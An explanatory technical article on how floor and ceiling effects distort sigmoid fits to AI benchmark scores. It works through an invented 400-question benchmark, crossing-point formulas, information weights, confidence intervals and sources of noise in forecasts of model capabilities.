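# Floor and ceiling effects when fitting sigmoid curves to benchmark scores

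## The fitted curve, its floor and its ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, usually by accuracy, the share a model gets right. Plotted against model strength, accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with the weakest models scoring about what guessing would earn and the strongest getting nearly everything right. Forecasters fit a sigmoid, a mathematical S-shaped curve, to the scores of existing models and use it to predict where future models will reach a chosen score. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard for a group of models that they all score near the bottom despite differences in ability. A ceiling effect occurs when the test is so easy for them that they all score near the top. Both effects make forecasting harder because scores from a flat part of the curve give little indication of where the steep part lies.

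Suppose every model a laboratory has tested for a worrying capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, scores near chance, and someone must forecast the scale of training at which a model will pass 80%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that such forecasts would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities, but small models that score near zero on hard benchmarks provide no trend to extrapolate. Policy can also depend on these forecasts. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) considers decision makers who want rules that take effect once an AI system crosses a set threshold of danger. In its theoretical model, gaps in testing push estimates of danger further below the true level and make evaluators notice the crossing late.

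### Four parameters

The curve in question is

p(x) = g + (A − g) · s(b(x − m)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here p(x) is the accuracy to expect from a model at position x, and x is the scale variable, the quantity that runs along the horizontal axis. It might be the release date, or the logarithm of the compute that went into training. The function s is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. (Other S-shaped functions can take its place.)

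The floor, g, is the accuracy the curve approaches for very weak models. It is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, which is the accuracy of random guessing, and about zero on open-ended questions. The ceiling, A, is the highest accuracy the curve can approach. Ideally it would be 100%, but errors in the benchmark can lower it, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

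The midpoint, m, is the value of x at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, that halfway accuracy is 62.5%, not 50%. The slope, b, sets how fast the curve rises per unit of x around the midpoint. Ho and colleagues interpret it as reflecting how widely the tasks on a benchmark vary in difficulty. Models go from failing most questions to passing most of them over a short range of ability if the questions are about equally hard, and over a longer range if the benchmark mixes easy and very hard questions.

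An invented benchmark makes this concrete. It has 400 four-option questions, so g = 0.25, and no faulty ones, so A = 1. The scale variable is the base-10 logarithm of training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer), which means that one unit of x is a tenfold increase in compute. The true midpoint is m = 26 and the true slope is b = 2. Between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 FLOP accuracy climbs by about 35 percentage points, and the middle four-fifths of the whole rise takes a factor of roughly 160 in compute. But the developers have built only four models so far, all of them below the midpoint:

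| Training compute (FLOP) | x | Expected accuracy | Expected correct answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 | 25.0% | 100 |
| 10^23 | 23 | 25.2% | 101 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 26.3% | 105 |
| 10^25 | 25 | 33.9% | 136 |

In real life nobody knows m and b, of course. The forecaster has four noisy scores and has to work backwards.

Psychologists have used this sort of curve for a long time, with the strength of a stimulus in place of compute. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, had rats judge whether a train of clicks or flashes was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. An ideal observer would be right every time on the easiest trials, so the curve of "fast" answers would run from 0 to 1. The rats' curves levelled off short of both ends. One standard criterion for comparing statistical models rejected the curve with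 its ends fixed at 0 and 1 in 15 of 17 rats, and another rejected it in all 17. The two extra parameters, in other words, were describing something the animals did. (The S in that study was the cumulative normal distribution, a close cousin of the logistic.)

### From a threshold to a crossing point

The forecaster's question concerns a threshold T, such as 80%, and the answer is the crossing point x*, the value of x at which the curve reaches T. Finding it is a matter of turning the formula around. Start by setting p(x*) = T, subtracting the floor and dividing by the distance between floor and ceiling:

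q = (T − g)/(A − g).

The number q is the fraction of the climb from floor to ceiling that a model has completed when it scores T. By the formula for the curve, q = s(b(x* − m)). The inverse of the logistic function is the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), so b(x* − m) = ln(q/(1 − q)), and therefore

x* = m + ln(q/(1 − q))/b.

For the invented benchmark and a threshold of 80%, q is 0.55/0.75, or 0.733. The odds are 2.75 to 1, their natural logarithm is 1.01, and dividing by the slope of 2 gives 0.51. The true curve crosses 80% at x = 26.51, which is about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 32 times the compute of the largest model in the table.

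The slope b is in the formula's denominator, so an error in b moves the crossing even when the midpoint m is right. A forecaster who assumed a slope of 1 would put the crossing at 27.01 and overstate the required compute by a factor of 3.2. An error in m shifts the crossing by an equal amount, and because x is a logarithm, an error of one unit in m is a tenfold error in compute.

The formula can also have no answer. If T equals A, then q is 1 and the odds are infinite; if T is above A, the odds are negative and have no logarithm. No crossing exists in either case. On a benchmark whose ceiling is 78%, no amount of compute brings the expected score to 80%, and a forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would nevertheless produce a definite and quite spurious figure. (The same breakdown occurs at the other end for a threshold at or below the floor, though few people would choose one.)

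The curve describes expected accuracy, which crosses 80% at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A particular model trained with exactly that much compute would score above 80% about half the time, depending on luck with the 400 questions.

### Compute, dates and the length of tasks

Fits against compute are the most direct application. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts problems and a reward for success shapes its later attempts. They write the pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

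R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B),

which looks different from the formula above and is in fact the same curve. Take x as log10 C and m as log10 Cmid, and set b to B times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3B; the two expressions then match term by term. The floor in their version is the level at which the run starts, R0, so it need not be a guessing rate. The points on the curve come from successive moments of one training run, where the invented benchmark has separate models. In one test they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and extrapolated to 100,000, and the later scores followed the extrapolation closely. That is encouraging, but it is a doubling of compute within a single run that was already well under way. The invented forecaster needs a factor of 32, starting from models that have barely left the floor.

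Developers often keep their training compute secret, so forecasters use release dates instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fit benchmark scores as a sigmoid of either log-compute or release date. They treat release date as a reasonable summary of growing compute and improving algorithms together, though they concede that there is no inherent reason why a date should affect a model's ability. For their actual forecasts, they fit a straight line from release date to a rating based on users' votes, and then a sigmoid from that rating to the benchmark score. This gives a distribution of dates for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For both benchmarks, they assume a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with open-ended scores, they set the ceiling at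 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable performance.

In the third application the horizontal axis belongs to the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled humans anything from a second to 30 hours, timed people on most of them, and had each model attempt each task about eight times. Then they fitted one curve per model:

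p = s(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies h and β for each model. This is the general sigmoid with x = log t, midpoint log h, a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and a slope of −β. Because of the minus sign the curve falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability. The 50% horizon is simply h, since q = 0.5 makes the logarithm of the odds vanish. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, Kwa and colleagues found about 110 minutes.

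Horizons at other probabilities follow from the crossing formula. An 80% horizon requires odds of 4 to 1, so its logarithm lies ln(4)/β below log h. In the METR data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or roughly 18 to 28 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. To study and forecast progress, Kwa and colleagues then plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms, which gave a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Floor and ceiling effects still matter when fitting the sigmoid that measures each horizon. For example, if a model succeeds at nearly every task, its curve falls beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate of h is a guess.

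### Differences that the scores hide

In the table for the invented benchmark, the first three models differ a hundredfold in training compute but by only about five correct answers out of 400. A reader who saw only their scores would think them equally capable. The top of the curve is just as flat. Models at 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP would score 98.7% and 99.8%, also a gap of about five questions. Ho and colleagues give examples of both situations with real models. The original GPT and GPT-2 would each score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. And o1 and o3, two OpenAI models of different strength, would both probably ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

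*Implications for post critical illness trial design*, a study of recovery after sepsis, uses a rule of thumb from medical research that counts a floor or ceiling effect as relevant when more than 15% of patients have the lowest or highest possible score. This rule works poorly for multiple-choice benchmarks, because a model that guesses practically never scores zero. On 400 four-option questions, it might get 92 right the first time and 109 the next. The floor is therefore a scatter of scores around 25%, which can be mistaken for small differences in ability.

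Van Adrichem and colleagues have direct evidence that models scoring at the floor still differ in ability. They tested Delphi, a series of language models trained in the same way at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Below 10^22 FLOP, the models score at the noise floor. The researchers then gave the models worked solutions with some of the words masked. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%, and whatever share of the words was visible, larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. Using a partial solution is a somewhat different skill from finding one, so the models may not differ in the same proportions on the original task, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that they are all equally incapable.

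*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides comparable evidence at the ceiling. The experiment used only questions that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, and only the newer models' transcripts that reached correct answers, so accuracy could not distinguish the models. An AI judge compared the transcripts in pairs, and its verdicts predicted the newer models' ability on harder questions with 5.3 times less error than a weak baseline, which assigned every newer model the average ability of the earlier ones. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat that baseline in four of ten periods. Still, any consistent success means that models with identical perfect scores were solving the questions in detectably different ways.

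Ceiling effects are common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They call a benchmark "stagnated" if the top models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. For example, five leading models that all score around 40% may lack the same skill, and a new training method could separate their scores again. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a proxy for the ceiling, whereas A in the sigmoid is the level the curve approaches, and possibly no model has come near it yet.

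## How much a score near chance or near the maximum tells you

Fisher information measures how much an observation tells you about an unknown quantity. It compares how far the expected result moves when that quantity changes with how much the result varies by chance. A kitchen scale whose needle moves a centimetre per kilogram and trembles by a millimetre gives good information about weight. If the needle trembled just as much but moved only a hundredth of a millimetre per kilogram, the scale would be nearly useless. A benchmark has the same problem near its floor and ceiling, where a change in a model's ability moves the expected score very little compared with the noise.

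### The weight of one score

For a benchmark, the unknown quantity is a model's position on the curve, z = b(x − m), which is 0 at the midpoint and negative below it. Suppose the model gets each of n questions right with probability p. Its score then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the tremble of the needle. The movement depends on how steep the curve is. Since p = g + (A − g)s(z), and the derivative of the logistic function is s(1 − s), a small increase in z raises the expected score by (A − g)s(1 − s) times that increase. Dividing the movement by the tremble and squaring the result gives the information, or weight, of the score:

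w = n(A − g)²[s(1 − s)]² / [p(1 − p)].

(The textbook derivation arrives at the same formula. The log-likelihood of k correct answers is k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p), apart from a constant. Its derivative with respect to p is (k − np)/[p(1 − p)], which has variance n/[p(1 − p)], and the chain rule multiplies this by the squared steepness.)

Weights from independent scores add, and a score with weight w locates a model on the curve with a standard error of roughly 1/√w. Adaptive exams use the same quantity. De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior (2017), in *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim*, give the formula for a single exam question, and their software can use it to pick the question that will be most informative about the test taker. A forecaster can't choose questions this way, because every model answers the same 400.

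The table below gives the weights for the invented benchmark, with a hypothetical fifth model at the midpoint. The last column assumes that someone knows the curve exactly and estimates a model's training compute from its score alone.

| Training compute (FLOP) | s | Expected accuracy | Weight w | One standard error, as a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.0003 | 25.0% | 0.0001 | 10^43 |
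| 10^23 | 0.0025 | 25.2% | 0.007 | 700,000 |
| 10^24 | 0.018 | 26.3% | 0.36 | 7 |
| 10^25 | 0.119 | 33.9% | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 10^26 (midpoint) | 0.5 | 62.5% | 60 | 1.2 |

The factors of 10^43 and 700,000 mean only that the model can't be located from its score. The weights of the four real models sum to 11.4, and the largest model supplies 97% of that. A standard way to count effective observations is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 1.07, so the forecaster has little more than one effective data point. Together, the four models provide about a fifth as much information as a single model at the midpoint. Estimating both the slope and the midpoint requires at least two informative models, so this fit will be very imprecise.

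A score is most informative slightly above the curve's midpoint, because lucky guesses matter less as accuracy rises. With a 25% floor, the weight peaks at about 62, when a model scores 68%.

### What guessing and faulty questions cost

A model that has completed 2% of the climb from floor to ceiling scores 2% on open-ended questions, and each question contributes a weight of 0.0196. On four-option questions, it scores 26.5%, and each question contributes 0.0011, about 18 times less. The curve's smaller range, 75 percentage points instead of 100, accounts for less than a factor of two. The remaining factor of ten comes from the noise of lucky guesses. At this point on the curve, matching 400 open-ended questions would take about 7,000 four-option questions.

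Further down the gap widens. Close to a floor of zero, the weight per question is roughly s, while close to a floor of 25% it is roughly 3s². A model with a tenth of the s therefore has a tenth of the weight on open-ended questions and a hundredth of it on multiple-choice ones. If the four invented models took an open-ended test with the same midpoint and slope, their weights would be 0.13, 0.99, 7.1 and 42, and the model at 10^24 FLOP would start to be useful. (Removing the answer options also tends to make questions harder, so in reality the midpoint would move too.)

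A score near the maximum is more informative than one near chance, provided that the questions are sound. With a 25% floor and a 100% ceiling, a model that has completed 98% of the climb scores 98.5%, and each question has a weight of 0.0146. That is 13 times the weight per question for a model 2% of the way up from the guessing floor. A strong model rarely makes mistakes on a flawless test, so each mistake is informative. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, the ceiling drops to 95% and the weight per question falls to 0.0031. The model then misses 6.4% of the questions, and most of those misses are unavoidable for any model, which obscures the few that reflect its ability. These figures also assume that the forecaster knows the ceiling. Someone who is unsure whether it is 95% or 97% learns even less from such a score.

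### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

One way to fit a sigmoid is to convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line to the results. This doesn't work for scores of 0% or 100%, because the conversion would require taking the logarithm of zero or dividing by zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the conversion first subtracts the 25% floor, so any score at or below 25% has no logit either. A model that guesses scores that low about half the time. Dropping such models biases the fit, because the guessing models that remain are the ones that scored above 25% by luck.

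A score of zero still puts an upper bound on the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of missing all n questions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3. With 95% confidence, zero out of 400 means an accuracy below about 0.75%, while zero out of 20 means only that it is below 14%. By the same argument, a perfect score on n questions puts the accuracy above 1 − 3/n. A fit should treat both results as one-sided bounds. On the open-ended version of the invented benchmark, zero out of 400 would place a model below about 10^23.6 FLOP but would not show how far below.

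The usual error bar is unreliable in these cases. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed score and relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The standard error for n questions, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), uses the observed score p̂ in place of the true accuracy, so the error bar has zero width at 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real 20-question test of tool use. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers, fails in the same way because resampling 20 wrong answers produces only wrong answers. The usual error bar can also be too narrow away from the extremes. In simulations where the true accuracy could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5%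 of the time.

For a single model on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation computed at p instead of at the observed score. Writing c for 1.96, its centre is (p̂ + c²/2n)/(1 + c²/n), and it extends to either side by

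c√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + c²/4n²) / (1 + c²/n).

The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, and ends with a Beta distribution whose parameters are one plus the number of right answers and one plus the number of wrong ones. For zero out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16.1% and the Bayesian one from 0.1% to 16.1%. Another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary, and here it reaches 16.8%. (All three leave 2.5% for each tail, so they extend a little further than the one-sided 14%.)

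The expected numbers of right and wrong answers are a better guide than the number of questions to whether the usual error bar is suitable, and both should be well above a handful. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this error bar for tests with many questions, and his examples include a coding test with 164. Bowyer and colleagues warn against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions but decline to name a cutoff. Near the floor of an open-ended test, even a few hundred may not be enough. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has a 13% chance of missing every question on a 400-question test, and its error bar would then have zero width.

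At a guessing floor, a good interval for accuracy gives a nearly useless interval for a model's position on the curve. A model that gets 100 out of 400 questions right has a normal interval of 20.8% to 29.2% and a Wilson interval of 21.0% to 29.5%, so the choice between them hardly matters for accuracy. But converting the Wilson interval to compute with the curve gives a range that covers every amount up to about 10^24.6 FLOP, which includes three of the four invented models.

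Small tests make these problems worse. On a 30-question mathematics competition, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small reasoning tests and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent answers to 30 fixed questions cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the upper figure probably has another explanation, perhaps that it is the range of the scores. Even 5 points is nearly four times the 1.3 points by which the invented model at 10^24 FLOP exceeds chance.

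### Questions that come in groups

The formula for w treats the n questions as independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions. Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between answers in the same group to the usual variance. The adjusted standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Variance is the square of the standard error, so DROP gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions, and MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much as 700.

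*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a rule from survey research that predicts the size of the loss. Grouping questions multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. If the invented benchmark had 80 passages with five questions each and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 2.2, and a model at the midpoint would have a weight of 27 instead of 60. A model that guesses at random would lose no weight, since independent guesses are uncorrelated even when the questions share a passage, so grouping most reduces the weight of the few models whose scores are informative.

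Clustered standard errors also need many clusters. *GYROval* gives a customary minimum of about 50, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. The same problem affects small panels of models. When the clusters are 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of up to 100 grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group gave proper coverage throughout. That model had an advantage because they used it to generate the data, but this does not explain why the clustered standard errors failed.

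### More questions, more runs or more models

A score can differ from the curve for two reasons. The first is question-sampling noise, which arises because the benchmark has a finite number of questions. For one run through a test of independent questions, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, the same quantity used to compute w. The second is between-model scatter, the difference between models at the same x that would remain even if the test had infinitely many questions. For example, one model may have had a luckier training run or better data.

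Question-sampling noise itself has two parts. A different draw of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Let Vq be the variance, from question to question, of the model's chance of success, and Va the average variance of its answers to a given question. The two add up to p(1 − p). If the model takes the whole test R times and the between-model scatter has variance τ², the variance of its average score around the curve is

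τ² + Vq/n + Va/(nR).

Adding questions shrinks the last two terms, while adding runs shrinks only the last. Adding independently trained models averages out the scatter and much of the answer noise. But if every model takes the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores.

| Source of error | More questions | More runs per model | More models, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
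| Choice of questions (Vq) | reduces it | no effect | reduces only the part the models do not share |
| Randomness of answers (Va) | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it |
| Between-model scatter (τ²) | no effect | no effect | reduces it |

In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited runs would remove two-thirds of the sampling variance. Extra runs can help much less on real tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little for repetition to average out. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They used a low temperature,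 which makes answers less random, so the gain could be larger elsewhere. They estimate that a second run becomes worthwhile once writing a new problem costs more than about three and a half model answers.

Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gives an uncertainty interval that is too narrow or too wide, depending on the forecast. If the 99 problems stand for programming ability in general, Zhou and colleagues found that the interval is about half as wide as it should be. If the forecast concerns a score on those exact 99 problems, the choice of problems is no longer a source of error, and the interval is about twice as wide as it should be. The second case includes a prediction that some model will reach 80% on a named benchmark, but not a prediction that it will be able to carry out cyberattacks.

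Wang reports that answer noise is typically larger than question noise, but this is for the difference between two models on the same questions, where most of the shared difficulty cancels. The single-model figures are the relevant ones for locating one model on a curve.

Lowering the temperature to zero makes repeated runs agree without making the score more accurate. In a true/false example by Miller, the change turns all the answer noise into question noise and leaves the total for a single run unchanged. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, therefore cautions against reading its small variation between seeds as an error bar. Three runs of one model at zero temperature had standard deviations below half a point on every task measured, but all three used the same questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a 37-question detective test, puts run-to-run noise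 at 0.08 and question noise at 0.15 on its own scoring scale, for a combined 0.17 that even unlimited runs would reduce only to 0.15.

Between-model scatter takes more compute to measure, since it requires training the same model again. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed for their starting values. On five of their 14 tests, the standard deviation between seeds was larger than the standard error from question sampling. They describe the seed variation as generally well below the 95% confidence interval from question sampling, but they are comparing one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. One of the five tests is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the models scored at chance. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, where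 independent guessing would give 0.37. Some models may have preferred particular answer letters, which could make models with no relevant ability differ by more than the binomial formula predicts.

Scores vary more between runs in other training set-ups. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, while the standard error from sampling is about 1.7 points (±3.4 at 95% confidence). Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the study comes from a small company testing its own models. Still, one of the three runs evidently went wrong, and testing on more questions would not have corrected it.

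Scores from repeated training runs can also fall into two groups instead of following a bell curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layers of a small language model with random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near 0% on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. A larger model had no failing group. Resetting the final layers only approximates training from scratch, but small models trained from scratch on arithmetic also split into two groups. If larger models behave the same way, scores may vary most on the steep part of the curve, where they are otherwise most informative.

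When x is training compute, models from different developers add more scatter. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) assumes that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Five models from one efficient family would all lie on the same side of the curve, and adding a sixth from that family would not correct the error. For developers who cannot afford to repeat a large training run, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved versions of a single run. This cannot detect a problem that affected the whole run, or a difference between families.

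Scatter among models with the same compute also changes the weights. If their positions on the z scale have a standard deviation of t, the variance of the curve's position as estimated from one score rises from 1/w to 1/w + t². The score's weight becomes 1/(1/w + t²), which cannot exceed 1/t². If t is 0.5 for the invented benchmark, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute, the weight cannot exceed 4.

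| Training compute (FLOP) | 400 questions, no scatter | 400 questions, with scatter | 1,600 questions, with scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 10^24 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 10^25 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Increasing the benchmark from 400 to 1,600 questions adds almost no weight in the fit for a model at the curve's midpoint, whereas a second, independently trained model of the same size would nearly double the weight there. For the model at 10^24 FLOP, the extra questions triple the weight. Yet even with 1,600 questions, that model gets less than half the weight of the model at 10^25 FLOP with 400.

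## Deciding where the floor and the ceiling lie

A forecaster can get values for the floor g and the ceiling A in three ways. The first is to fix them from outside knowledge, such as the number of answer options or an audit of the answer key. The second is to estimate them together with the slope and midpoint. The third is to rescale the scores so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling 1, and then fit a curve with two parameters instead of four.

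Rescaling turns a score p̂ into (p̂ − g)/(A − g), the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the model appears to have covered. Psychologists call this correction Abbott's formula, and *Fitting the psychometric function* treats the four-parameter curve as an extended version of it. Rescaling requires values for g and A, so it has all the problems of fixing them in the curve. The two methods would produce the same curve if scores had no noise, but with real scores they differ near the floor.

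### Guessing and the floor

On a multiple-choice test, the obvious floor is one divided by the number of options, and psychologists often fix it at that value. In *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) had people judge which of two wrist movements was larger. They set the floor at 50% because people should be guessing when the two movements are identical. Fixing the floor in advance requires no data and adds no uncertainty to the fit.

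Setting the floor to zero on a multiple-choice test is a serious mistake. Suppose a curve with g = 0 is fitted to the expected scores of the four invented models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the scores most probable. The curve has a slope of 0.14 instead of 2, and it crosses 80% at about 10^40 FLOP, nearly fourteen orders of magnitude too high. This happens because the flat stretch at 25% is fitted as part of the climb, and a curve that starts at zero can only pass through 25% at 10^22 FLOP and 34% at 10^25 by rising very slowly. The error is much smaller for scores near the top. Between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, a zero floor would give a slope of 1.97, close to the true 2.

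Estimating the floor from the scores makes sense when nobody knows what score guessing would earn, and van Adrichem and colleagues do so in their hinted scaling laws. But the estimate has to be very accurate. The two weakest invented models answer 800 questions between them, so the estimated floor has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A curve through the expected scores of the two largest models crosses 80% at 10^26.5 FLOP with the correct floor of 25%, at 10^26.0 with a floor of 26%, and at 10^26.9 with a floor of 24%. Moving the floor from 24% to 26% therefore changes the compute at the crossing by a factor of eight. Most of this sensitivity comes from the model at 10^24 FLOP, which is only 1.3 points above chance.

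Nominal chance can be the wrong floor too. A model that always answers C scores the share of questions whose correct answer is C. A model that refuses to answer or ignores the required format scores below chance, as some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues retrained did on MMLU. If a guessing model gives a readable answer to only 60% of four-option questions, it scores 15% on average, and no curve with a floor of 25% can pass through that point. Lowering the floor to 15% for every model would be wrong, since the others give readable guesses. Giving each unreadable answer a quarter of a point brings the model back to 25% on average. This correction is reasonable if the forecast is about knowledge and the failures come from formatting. If larger models follow the format better, uncorrected scores will rise with compute before the models know any more of the answers.

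Rescaling also gives a negative score to about half of the models that guess. Such a score makes little sense as a fraction of a climb, but replacing it with zero raises the average, because it removes the effect of bad luck and keeps that of good luck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made this replacement for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. Its formula in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate, divides by the distance to the maximum and replaces any negative result with zero. On 400 four-option questions, the effect on the invented models would be as follows.

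| Training compute (FLOP) | True fraction of the climb | Average rescaled score after cutting off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 10^23 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 10^24 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 10^25 | 11.9% | 11.9% |

A curve through the last two averages has a slope of 1.76 and overstates the compute needed to reach 80% by a factor of 1.6. On a 100-question test, a model that guesses every answer would average 2.3%. How much this matters for WeirdML depends on how many of its scores are near the guessing rate.

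Keeping the negative values avoids the bias, but the usual formula for noise can still understate the noise in a rescaled score. For the model at 10^23 FLOP, it gives a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The true figure is 2.9 points, because lucky guesses still add noise, which the rescaling magnifies. Epoch AI fitted its rescaled scores by least squares, which doesn't use that formula but assumes that scores at the floor are as noisy as any others. Fitting the original counts of right answers, with g and A included in the curve, is safer.

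### Faulty questions and the ceiling

Suppose that a share e of the answers in a multiple-choice key are wrong. A model that doesn't know an answer still picks the option in the key with probability g. A model that does know it gets the point if the key is right and loses it if the key is wrong. If the model knows a fraction s of the answers, its expected accuracy is

(1 − s)g + s(1 − e) = g + (1 − e − g)s.

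This is still a sigmoid with the same floor, but its ceiling is 1 − e. Wrong answer keys therefore lower the scores of the strongest models the most.

Errors in a benchmark can put its ceiling far below 100%. In FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, combines it with dozens of other benchmarks in an index of model capability. It first rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and, where it knows the error rate, the highest achievable score is 1. For the original FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% and 60%.

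A model that scored 48% on a test with a true maximum of 60% solved 80% of what was attainable, since 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. A forecaster who didn't know about the errors would place that model just below the midpoint of the curve. With a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in compute, the correction moves the model up the curve as far as 5.4 times more compute would. The threshold needs the same conversion, because this model has reached 80% of the attainable score, but no model can reach a raw score of 80% if the maximum really is 60%.

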